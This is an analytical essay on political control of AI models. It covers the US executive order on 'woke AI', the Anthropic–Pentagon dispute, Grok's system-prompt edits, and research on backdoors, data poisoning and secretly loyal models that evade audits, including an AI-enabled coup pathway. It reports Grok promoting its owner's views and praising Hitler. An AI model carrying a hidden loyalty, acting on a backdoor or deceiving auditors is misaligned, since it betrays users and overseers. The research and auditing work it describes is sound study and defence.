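The administration defends the order by arguing that ideology makes AI less accurate. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) describes the order as protection against biased answers. The order's examples include an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. Someone preparing a history exhibition would want that corrected, whatever their politics. The concern about slant also has some basis in the training data, since Ceron and colleagues found far more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in the post-training text they examined.

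Suppose a federal agency uses a model to summarise 50,000 public comments on a proposed rule. If the model gives one side's arguments more space, the agency will get a false picture of what the public thinks, and no voter chose that slant. A government can reasonably refuse to pay for such a system, just as it can refuse to pay for inaccurate maps. The order also says that the government should hesitate to regulate models sold on the private market. Trump was less restrained in his own remarks. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that he encouraged all American companies to join him in rejecting "poisonous Marxism in our technology".

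Critics can reply that the government, as the buyer, gets to define neutrality even though it has political opponents. The order names only one ideology and counts "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among that ideology's concepts, though both are also subjects of academic research. If an official asks whether employers discriminate without meaning to, the truth-seeking principle requires the model to report what researchers have found, including where they disagree. Another official could call the same answer a breach of neutrality, and the order doesn't explain which principle takes precedence.

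The guidance and the Department of Energy's clause leave out the words "such as DEI". This makes them more even-handed, and a later administration could use the clause against a conservative slant. But the omission doesn't reduce the discretion of whoever is in office. If the department asked a model to compare the costs of wind and gas power and senior officials disliked the result, they could report it as viewpoint bias. Even if the company was right, it might decide that changing the answer would be cheaper than a long dispute. The energy secretary could then cite the model in a speech as a neutral source.

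The clause offers some protection against this, because the department must act reasonably when it declares a breach and the company gets time to correct the problem. But the company gives its test results only to the government, and only on request. If the department published the tests, the results and every correction it demanded, outsiders could judge whether it had objected to a slant or to an inconvenient fact.

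### The Anthropic dispute

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, shows how hard a government can press a supplier. The dispute was over what the military could use Claude for, not what Claude says about politics. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how it began.

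American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the department had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Anthropic's terms let the military analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see what the department asked Claude, or alter or shut down a model it had already delivered.

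A customer can have harmless reasons for wanting a model changed. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the government to make the model usable for the agency. A disease agency has good reason to ask questions that a public chatbot should refuse.

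In autumn 2025 the defence department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that the law had not anticipated the surveillance AI would make possible. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

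On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin pointed out that the threats conflict, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential.

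Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Hegseth's ban threatened far more than the company's agreement with the department, worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in cancelled contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

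The department had applied the label under two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Lin issued a temporary order in the company's favour on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, and a final ruling on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticism protected by the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech, and had denied it a chance to respond first. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. On 4 March, a day after the formal decision to label Anthropic a risk, the official who had written the case against it emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. Lin stressed that the department remained free to choose another supplier.

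The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the law behind it depends on what a company does, not on its motives. He thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and allowed by the contract. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed, taking the view that the law doesn't treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

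Lin's ruling relied on evidence that Anthropic can't change a model after delivery, while Katsas's stressed that the company builds restrictions in beforehand. Both points are correct, and each new version could contain new restrictions. The department tests every version before using it, but a test could miss a refusal that occurs only in rare situations. Its fear was similar to that of a citizen who suspects that a government has shaped a chatbot, because neither can fully check what the developer has trained into the model.

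The September ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but it doesn't ban Claude from the rest of the government. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

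### Should a company be able to refuse?

Hegseth argued that the president and the American people should direct the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". No voter approved Anthropic's terms, and Congress can ban a use of AI. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told him the department would have to call the company for permission, in real time, to make an exception to one of its limits. The delay could cost lives during a missile attack. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in military decisions beyond its usage terms, and Amodei had said publicly that those decisions belong to the department.

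A company can answer that declining a job is different from governing. In February, Hegseth himself told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. The state loses little if one of five capable companies refuses, but if only one company can do the work, or all five refuse, the refusal is close to a veto. So the democratic objection depends heavily on how many good alternatives there are.

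Allowing "all lawful uses" may also permit surveillance that lawmakers never imagined, because they wrote the rules before AI could analyse millions of people's records. Until they update those rules, a supplier's refusal may be one of the few limits in practice. But it is a poor substitute for a law, because another company might refuse to help a government collect taxes or enforce labour rights, and voters can't remove a company's directors.

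It would be better for elected legislators to set the limits in public. Until they do, a limit that both sides can read in a contract is easier to defend than one hidden in a model. Choosing another supplier would also have respected the government's right to decide. Cutting Anthropic off from its other customers went much further and showed every other developer how expensive a refusal could be. A government that can punish a company this way in a dispute about weapons could try to do so over how a chatbot describes the government's economic record. It might not need a written rule, because companies would try to avoid the dispute.

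### Grok and its owner

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok. Ball and Hackemann describe how Musk publicly promised to "fix" Grok's answers on subjects where he disagreed with them, including left-wing violence and non-binary genders. Grok's tone changed soon afterwards. It also promoted the claim that white people in South Africa are victims of genocide.

The changes apparently came from Grok's system prompt. One new instruction was to be more "politically incorrect". Grok then gave antisemitic answers, praised Hitler and denied the number of people killed in the Holocaust.

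Ball and Hackemann regard Grok's claims about South Africa as a deliberate effort to promote Musk's politics. But they rely on press reports, and Grok's answers alone can't show who ordered a change. An employee who edited the instructions without permission could have caused the same answers.

An owner has good reason to start with the system prompt, because it is easier to change than the model's training. The service places this prompt before the user's first message, and the model processes both as one text. An edit takes effect in the next conversation, and restoring the old wording undoes it. To get the same result through retraining, the company would have to collect examples of the answers it wanted, train the model on them, check that it hadn't become worse at other tasks and replace every running copy. Undoing that would require more training or a return to saved weights, which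 could lose other improvements made since.

A system prompt can also be imprecise. "Politically incorrect" sets no clear limit, so a model has to rely on how people use the phrase in its training text, often alongside bigotry. That may be how an instruction about tone led Grok to praise Hitler. A more careful operator could tell a model to mention new jobs first whenever someone asks about the budget, and few users would notice. Some models would respond less than Grok did, since Bianchi and colleagues found that political system prompts barely affected most of the models they tested.

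An operator can hide a change by reversing it quickly. Suppose an operator adds the instruction about jobs for the 12 hours around a budget speech, and an outside group tests the chatbot once a week at a random time. The group would have about a 7% chance (12 of the week's 168 hours) of testing while the instruction is active. Even if it did, it might mistake the effect for the model's ordinary variation.

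Government customers can see more than the public. The Department of Energy's clause lets officials ask for any system prompt that materially affects a model's behaviour. It also requires contractors to give advance notice of important changes to training data, safety policies and filters. But that list doesn't include system prompts, so a contractor might argue that it could rewrite one without telling the department.

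Musk was also behind the Department of Government Efficiency, so one person can own an AI company and hold power in a government. Ball and Hackemann don't suggest that he changed Grok on the government's behalf. But an owner in that position could change a model for the government without a contract clause or a threat, and the public might never see a written order.

### National models outside China

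A government can also build its own model or pay for one. Ball and Hackemann cite a report by Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political freedom, on governments interfering with models and trying to develop ones that fit their political agendas. They name Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran, but don't describe any of these countries' models or say which governments interfered with existing models and which built their own. The list is evidence that these governments are interested, but readers can't tell from it how far they have succeeded.

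Governments can have good reasons to want a national model. Foreign models may work badly in the country's main language, and a foreign supplier could withdraw its service during a war or trade dispute. But a government that pays for the whole project can also choose the training text, the rules for post-training and the system prompt. China has done some of this. The Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, has developed a "mainstream values corpus" for training models, and in 2024 the internet regulator revealed plans for a chatbot based partly on Xi Jinping's political philosophy.

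Pretraining needs so much computing power that a smaller country would probably start with an open model from abroad. The resulting model could inherit another government's restrictions in addition to those the country adds. For instance, a Belarusian assistant built on Alibaba's Qwen might repeat Beijing's position on Taiwan.

A national model would help a government control what citizens read, especially if the government banned the alternatives. It would be less useful for defending a policy, because citizens who know the government built the model have an obvious reason to doubt its favourable answers. A favourable answer from a foreign company's chatbot looks independent.

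### The "censor's toolkit"

Developers use the term alignment for the work of making an AI system behave as people intend. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that researchers who improve alignment methods are unintentionally giving censors better tools. Their argument has four main steps:

1. Alignment methods make a model follow the intentions and values that somebody has chosen.
2. Nothing in the methods ensures that those values are good.
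3. A method that makes a model more reliable at refusing to explain bomb-making can therefore also make it more reliable at refusing to discuss a massacre.
4. Governments and AI companies have the power to choose those values, and some have already used it for censorship or manipulation.

The second step is clearest in methods that rely on written principles. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of principles, and the developer then trains it to prefer the better answers. If one principle requires the model to present both sides of a political dispute, a developer could replace it with an instruction to protect the nation's reputation and leave the rest of the process unchanged. Under the older method, the developer would have to collect new rankings from people who shared the government's views.

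Ball and Hackemann also think the consequences are growing. They cite a six-country survey in which the share of people using generative AI every week rose from 18% to 34% between 2024 and 2025. A few companies supply most of the models, so one decision can affect many of these users.

They call political influence on a model misuse only when it violates internationally recognised human rights, or serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who can neither see the decision nor challenge it. The American order doesn't clearly meet either test, because the government published it and companies can challenge it in court. Secretly using the order to punish accurate answers would come much closer. If Musk did have Grok changed to promote his own views without telling users, that would fit the second test.

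One objection is that the danger is exaggerated, because censors have simpler options and democracies have courts. A government can ban a foreign model outright, as China has done. Ball and Hackemann accept that the American constitution would probably stop the government from ordering companies to censor their models, but note that it may also protect an owner who slants a model. Lin's rulings support the first point. She issued a temporary order against the government within a month and later found that it had unlawfully punished a company for its criticism. But the appeals court then upheld a parallel penalty under another law.

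Developers can also use the same methods to make a model resist misuse. They could train it to refuse to invent a forecast for a minister, or to point out that an official has asked the same question ten times in search of a different answer. The defence department took this possibility seriously enough to treat Anthropic's power to build in restrictions as a security risk.

This reply is right about what the methods can do, but it is consistent with Ball and Hackemann's argument, because someone still has to choose what the model resists. Protective training also lasts only as long as the people who control the weights want it. A government with its own model can leave it out, and a new owner can remove it. Anyone can retrain an open model, which is how some developers have reduced the pro-Beijing slant in Qwen.

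A model's trained behaviour is probably better protected when a company keeps control of the weights and a government can only use the finished product. To change that behaviour, the government has to persuade or pressure the company, or go elsewhere. Researchers could try to strengthen this protection by making trained behaviour harder to remove, but methods that protect a model's honesty from a government could also stop dissidents from removing censorship.

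## Whether a model could be trained to be secretly loyal to a ruler

A hidden loyalty is a trained disposition to advance one person's or group's interests, concealed from users and overseers. It would be much harder to notice than China's controls on chatbots, because China publishes its rules and users can notice when a model refuses a question or repeats a slogan. A model with a hidden loyalty might compare hospitals, summarise public comments and criticise the budget as fairly as any other model, and favour the president only when an official asked whether the government may postpone an election. An auditor might ask it a thousand ordinary political questions and find no slant.

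A model could be secretly loyal to a foreign state, an executive at an AI company or another powerful actor, according to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 conference paper. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a summary of that paper, explains that such loyalties can differ in how often they take effect and how freely the model chooses what to do. A model with a very narrow loyalty would give a single fixed response to a password, which is little use to a ruler who wants favourable advice. If the loyalty were very broad, the model would look for ways to help the ruler in every conversation. Nobody knows yet whether current methods can produce a broad loyalty.

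### The argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that even a dictator depends on people who can refuse to cooperate: soldiers to enforce orders, civil servants to run the state and workers to keep the economy going. Mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If AI systems replaced enough soldiers and officials, a ruler would no longer have to win them over. The ruler might not need to replace the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

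These systems could be openly loyal. Forethought imagines an army that buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule about which comes first. Some of the robots might then carry out an illegal order, even though nobody had hidden how they were trained. Secrecy is useful when others would block an open loyalty, or when the person who benefits has no authority to give the orders.

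Forethought considers company executives the most likely people to instil a secret loyalty in a model, though government officials, senior employees and foreign states might also try. Executives already have much control over how their companies develop models, and they may eventually replace much of their staff with AI. The table shows the steps by which an executive could carry out a coup.

| Step | Evidence so far |
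|---|---|
| An executive has obedient AI systems develop the company's next model | Argued, though AI already does a growing share of development work |
| Those systems make the next model secretly loyal to the executive | Human researchers have produced narrow loyalties in fairly small models |
| Auditors fail to notice | Shown for some models and tests, but auditors do find other hidden behaviours |
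| The loyal model passes its loyalty to later models | Argued, though experiments have shown simpler traits passing between models through training text |
| Armed forces and ministries use the later models widely | Argued, though armed forces already use AI for some tasks |
| The models help to seize power | Argued |

If a loyalty can pass from one model to the next, nobody has to tamper with the military's own system. The loyalty may have been introduced several model generations before the system the army tests. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, a later Forethought article, predicts that such attacks will become potentially catastrophic once AI does AI research as well as human experts.

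In April 2025 Forethought conceded that it would be very difficult to give a prominent model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing. Training a model to deceive its users then took a lot of technical work, and the deception was basic and easy to discover. Forethought expects better AI to do more of that work and to make the deception more sophisticated. It also expects detection to improve, but worries that outside auditors will have weaker AI than the company they audit, or too little access to its models and training data.

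A model's secret loyalty could matter even without a coup. Forethought points out that such a model could give misleading advice to opponents of the person it serves. Suppose the finance ministry, parliament's budget office and the opposition all ask the same model what a pension reform would cost. If the model is secretly loyal to the president, all three could get the same slanted estimate and take their agreement as confirmation.

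### What researchers have produced

Researchers deliberately put hidden behaviour into models to find out whether it is possible and whether auditors can detect it. Some of these experiments involve a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested how much altered training text it takes to plant a backdoor in a model. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, trying to make each one produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. 100 altered documents were too few, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of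 the training text.

So an attacker may not need to control a fixed share of the web, which earlier research had assumed was necessary. But the backdoor in this experiment only made the model produce gibberish, which wouldn't help a ruler, and the experiment didn't test more complex behaviour. In a related test, further training on ordinary text gradually weakened a backdoor. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their backdoors would survive a commercial chatbot's post-training, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive.

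Lamerton and Roger (2026) came much closer to creating a model loyal to a ruler in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 to favour one politician. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would benefit the politician, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants.

In new test conversations, the loyalty appeared about 70% of the time when it was supposed to. It appeared at most 2.5% of the time when the user didn't hold such views, and at most 1% of the time when a different politician stood to benefit. For comparison, the researchers also trained one of the models with a simple backdoor, so that a trigger phrase made it produce a fixed sentence praising the politician. This worked almost every time, with less than a sixtieth as many training examples.

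This difference suggests that results on trigger phrases are weak evidence of how easily someone could create a useful loyalty. Even the loyalty to the politician was narrow, because the researchers had decided in advance when it should appear and roughly what the model should do. They didn't show that a model could recognise a new opportunity to help the politician, choose a plan and wait for the right moment.

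### How often auditors find hidden behaviour

Lamerton and Roger tested five ways of questioning the models from outside, with auditors who knew different amounts about the loyalty. They collected 30 answers for each technique, model and level of knowledge.

| What the auditor knew | Answers that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
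| The situation in which the loyalty appears, but not the politician | 0% |
| The politician, but not the situation | 0% to 17%, depending on the model and technique |

The 17% is a rate per answer, so an auditor can raise the chance of detection by collecting more answers. If each answer had an independent 17% chance of revealing the loyalty, an auditor who collected 20 answers would have a 98% chance of seeing it at least once. But 17% was the best result. Even when the auditor knew the politician's name, 8 of the 15 combinations of model and technique revealed nothing, and no technique exceeded about 3% on three further models.

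The auditor also has to recognise when an answer is a sign of secret loyalty. When an automated auditor knew both the politician and the situation, the smallest loyal model gave loyal-looking answers in 40% of conversations, but the original version, which nobody had trained to be loyal, gave them in 70%. A suspicious answer is therefore weak evidence unless the auditor can compare it with answers from an unaltered model or with answers about other politicians.

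Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor read random samples of 100 training conversations and rated how concerning each one was. When an eighth of the data taught the loyalty, 5 of the 7 conversations with the highest rating came from that part. When the share was about 3%, 1 of the 3 conversations with the highest rating did. These counts are small, but the proportions are well above chance, and a single suspicious conversation can be enough to start an investigation.

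However, these conversations encouraged extreme acts, which makes them fairly easy to spot. Conversations that taught a model to recommend the president's preferred judges would look much more ordinary. Lamerton and Roger also cite research suggesting that an attacker could design training data to evade such monitoring.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing on a wider range of hidden behaviours. Its 56 models had 14 behaviours between them, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

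With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations. The best tool, which had a second AI model write many varied texts for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the suspect model. Averaged across the tools, the success rate ranged from 51.3% for the easiest group of models to 22.2% for the hardest. Tools that examine a model's internal activity helped with some models but made the agent slightly worse on the hardest ones.

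Ten guesses is generous. Every model also had something to find, so these rates don't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a normal model. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a more capable one might do better. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective.

Some of the failures may have happened because there was little hidden behaviour to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the smaller models that accompany AuditBench. Only seven showed their documented behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to produce it and clearly more often than an unaltered model. But the main AuditBench results come from larger models, all of which showed their behaviour more strongly than the original model did.

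### Reasons for doubt

No government or company is known to have released a model with a deliberate secret loyalty. The closest case is Grok 4, which in July 2025 turned out to consult Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, it wasn't a secret loyalty, because nobody had deliberately trained the model to do this.

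The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist, since auditors miss many hidden behaviours even when they know a model has one. It is stronger evidence against a loyalty that influences everyday answers, because millions of users could notice the pattern. A loyalty that appeared only during a constitutional crisis could go unnoticed for years, but it would not help the ruler until the crisis came.

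Secrecy also depends on how many people know. If 30 employees know about a model's secret loyalty and each has an independent 5% chance of exposing it, the chance that it stays secret is 0.95^30, or about 21%. With three employees, it is about 86%. This is why Forethought's argument relies so much on AI replacing the staff who develop models. A ruler with a state laboratory could threaten employees into silence, but an employee who fled abroad could still talk.

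Even an executive working without staff might leave evidence. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a blog post that considers the threat serious, points out that the executive would have to instruct the AI doing the research in fairly plain language. A company could monitor those instructions, but that would help only if the executive couldn't switch off the monitoring or delete the records.

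The loyalty would then have to last, but companies keep training their models after release, which could gradually remove it. The loyalty could also spread too widely. The blog post describes a hypothetical attempt to make a model favour Kim Jong Un on Korean matters that instead makes it favour authoritarian governments everywhere, which people would soon notice. One of Lamerton and Roger's models showed its loyalty for the wrong politician in 19 of 100 tests. Their three main models almost never did, so this problem is avoidable for narrow loyalties, but it is unknown whether this holds for broad ones.

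Estimates also differ on how hard it would be to search for a loyalty. The blog post estimates that there are only about 25 especially likely beneficiaries, such as heads of AI companies and senior officials of powerful states, or 500 to 2,000 if every insider with access to training is included. Lamerton and Roger are more pessimistic, because an auditor must also guess the situation in which the loyalty appears. Testing a model for loyalty to 25 people in 40 situations, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 20,000 conversations. Testing for 2,000 people would take 1.6 million. Software could probably run 20,000 conversations, and citizens who suspect their own government already know which names to try, but it would be harder to think of the right 40 situations.

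A ruler might also be unable to tell whom the model was loyal to. The engineers could have made it loyal to themselves, to a general or to nobody, and it might look the same in ordinary use. The blog post suggests that auditors might be able to use the same method to find the loyalty.

According to *AI Integrity* (2026), a state caught making a model secretly loyal could face diplomatic damage and sanctions, and an insider could face criminal prosecution. A ruler who controls the courts may not fear prosecution at home, but would have trouble citing the model as an impartial adviser again. People would also have reason to doubt every earlier decision that the government had defended with the model's advice.

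A minister who only wants an endorsement for a policy has much safer options, such as choosing the question, the cut-off or the model. A hidden loyalty would be more useful for influencing people the regime doesn't control. For example, a president who expected to lose an election could leave a loyal model in the ministries, where the next government's officials might keep asking it for advice. They could switch to another supplier, but they would first need a reason to suspect the model.

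## What a slanted model does to the public and to the ruler

A regime gains little from slanting a model if the slant doesn't change users' minds. It may even lose, because ministers and their staff also use AI models, and a slant meant for the public can mislead them. The evidence about the public comes from experiments in which people talked to slanted or persuasive models. The evidence about rulers is thinner and comes mostly from theory and research on Chinese censorship.

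### Conversations with slanted models

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, recruited 299 Americans online, about half Democrats and half Republicans. They randomly assigned each person a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. All three were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and hidden instructions attached to the user's messages produced the slant. Participants knew they were talking to an AI but not that it might be biased.

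In one task, participants played a mayor dividing a city's remaining money among four services. They chose an initial split, sent it to the chatbot for comments, exchanged at least three messages with it and then chose a final split. The table shows how the average share of the budget changed, in percentage points, when the chatbot leaned towards the other party.

| Service | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
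|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

Some of this shift might have happened with any chatbot. But compared with the neutral one, the conservative chatbot clearly shifted Democrats' positions on education and veterans, and the liberal one clearly shifted Republicans' positions on education and public safety.

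In the other task, participants gave opinions on obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. The slanted chatbots had a clear effect in five of eight comparisons with the neutral one. In the other three, there may have been little room for more change. Republicans already tended to agree with the conservative chatbot on conservative subjects, and on liberal subjects the neutral chatbot had already moved participants from both parties to the left.

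The chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques whatever their slant, but they emphasised different topics. The conservative one, for example, mentioned citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices more often. A fact-checker would find few errors in answers slanted this way.

Only 54% of the people who used a slanted chatbot recognised that it was biased, and the study found no sign that recognising the bias protected them. This result is uncertain because the groups were small and people weren't randomly assigned to notice the bias. People who said they knew more about AI than most changed their opinions somewhat less in a few of the comparisons. Fisher and colleagues treat this as a reason for further research, not as proof that knowledge protects people. They also measured opinions only immediately after the conversation, which averaged five messages.

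### How persuasive newer models are

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested models much newer than GPT-3.5 in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers instructed the models to persuade by giving information.

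AI raised agreement by about 13 points more than a chat about a non-political topic did. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, managed about 8 points, professional canvassers about 7, and randomly chosen members of the public less than 5. The debaters could win up to £1,000, helped choose the topics and had about eight paid hours to research them. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

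The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants mostly could not tell which persuaders were giving them false information. A regime's chatbot could therefore persuade people without being truthful, as long as it made many claims.

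In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. So the AI can affect what people do as well as how they answer a questionnaire, though giving away part of a small bonus is much easier than changing one's vote.

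When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders, or any effect on a new decision about donating. A single conversation would have to take place shortly before an election to affect the vote much. A chatbot that people use every week could repeat its message, but these experiments didn't test whether repetition makes the effect last or grow.

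The company or government that controls a model can also decide which side it helps to persuade others. If every party in an election used the same model, its owner could let it argue for lower pensions but not against them. This would favour one side even though every party had equal access.

### People who expect propaganda

The people in these experiments were paid volunteers who had agreed to have a conversation. Those in the British experiments didn't know whether their partner was a person or a machine. Their policy discussions typically lasted 14 minutes.

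In a country where the government approves every chatbot, a woman may use one for recipes and her son's homework but never ask it about pensions. If she does ask, she may assume the answer is the official line. She may also suspect that someone keeps a record of the conversation, and so agree with an answer she doesn't believe and be counted as persuaded in a survey.

But people may expect a slant and still be swayed by it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. A more informative warning might work better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports some benefit from teaching people about the risk. Its general warning told participants that models can have motives beyond accuracy and may emphasise one side of an issue. A more specific version also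 told them which side the AI had been instructed to argue. An exiled newspaper could publish the general warning, but the people who wrote the instructions are best placed to give the specific one.

People can also compare an answer with their own experience. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* reports that in 2022, protests against China's COVID-19 lockdowns grew for months despite extensive online censorship and surveillance. A chatbot would have trouble convincing someone locked in a flat that the policy was going well. It has a better chance of persuading people about a trade treaty or a distant war, which most users have no direct experience of. Consistent with this, the AI's lead over human persuaders in the British experiments was larger among people who knew less about the subject.

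Censorship could make the effect last longer than it did in Britain, where participants went back to a free press and to friends who could argue the other side. People under censorship hear fewer counterarguments, and may not look for them even when they can. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave people in China access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Access alone didn't lead them to seek out politically sensitive information, but temporary encouragement did, and they kept doing so after the encouragement ended.

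A slanted model is therefore most likely to sway people on unfamiliar subjects and through frequent use. The size of the effect on a population that distrusts its government is unknown, because the volunteers in Britain and America are a poor guide to how such a population would respond.

### Why rulers are badly informed

An authoritarian ruler wants to stop opponents from organising and also wants to know what people really think. The political scientist Henry Farrell explains in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) why these aims conflict. If the ruler punishes complaints, people stop complaining, and the ruler can no longer tell how angry they are. A small protest can then spread with little warning, as happened in Tunisia before the Arab Spring. Officials whose careers depend on the figures they report add to the problem, because they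 have a reason to make those figures look better.

Repression can also affect who advises the ruler. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* models this mathematically. Repression reduces the immediate threat to a dictator but raises what he stands to lose if he falls. He therefore puts more weight on loyalty than on competence when choosing subordinates, which makes a serious mistake more likely. Even a rational dictator can end up badly informed this way.

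AI can look like a way round dishonest officials, since it can process millions of records without worrying about its career. But somebody has to produce the records. Suppose half of a country's districts have a bad harvest. Officials in the other half truthfully report a good one, while those with a bad harvest admit it only one time in five. The share of reports describing a good harvest is then:

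0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9

A model trained on these reports will estimate that about 90% of districts had a good harvest, when the true figure is 50%. More reports of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but no more accurate. If the government then demanded more grain because supplies looked plentiful, officials would have even more reason to hide shortages. If they admitted only one bad harvest in ten, the share of good reports would rise to 95% even though harvests had not improved.

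Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, argue that AI could trap autocracies in this kind of loop. They were responding partly to the historian Yuval Harari, who had suggested that AI might turn the concentration of information, a weakness of 20th-century dictatorships, into a decisive advantage. Their argument has four steps:

1. People in an autocracy distort information because honesty can cost them their careers or their freedom.
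2. A system trained on that information reproduces the distortion in its predictions.
3. The government acts on the predictions, and its actions create new data that seem to confirm them.
4. The country has few independent journalists, judges or opposition politicians who could expose the mistake.

The policing platform in Xinjiang shows how the third step could work. If developers treated the detention of people on its lists as evidence that they were dangerous, a system trained on that evidence would flag more people like them, even though nobody had tested whether the original suspicions were justified.

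Democracies also build faulty systems, as Australia did with Robodebt, but a lawsuit exposed that error. The difference from autocracies is one of degree, since a democratic government can also ignore criticism for years. Farrell later described the claims in the 2022 essay as plausible rather than proven.

### What censorship does to a regime's data

The political scientist Eddie Yang tested part of the argument in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. He reports that AI censors less accurately as repression increases, especially during political crises. People who fear punishment avoid certain subjects or use coded language, so the AI's training data contains fewer examples of dissent. In a crisis, they may start to say things they had kept to themselves, and the training data contains nothing similar.

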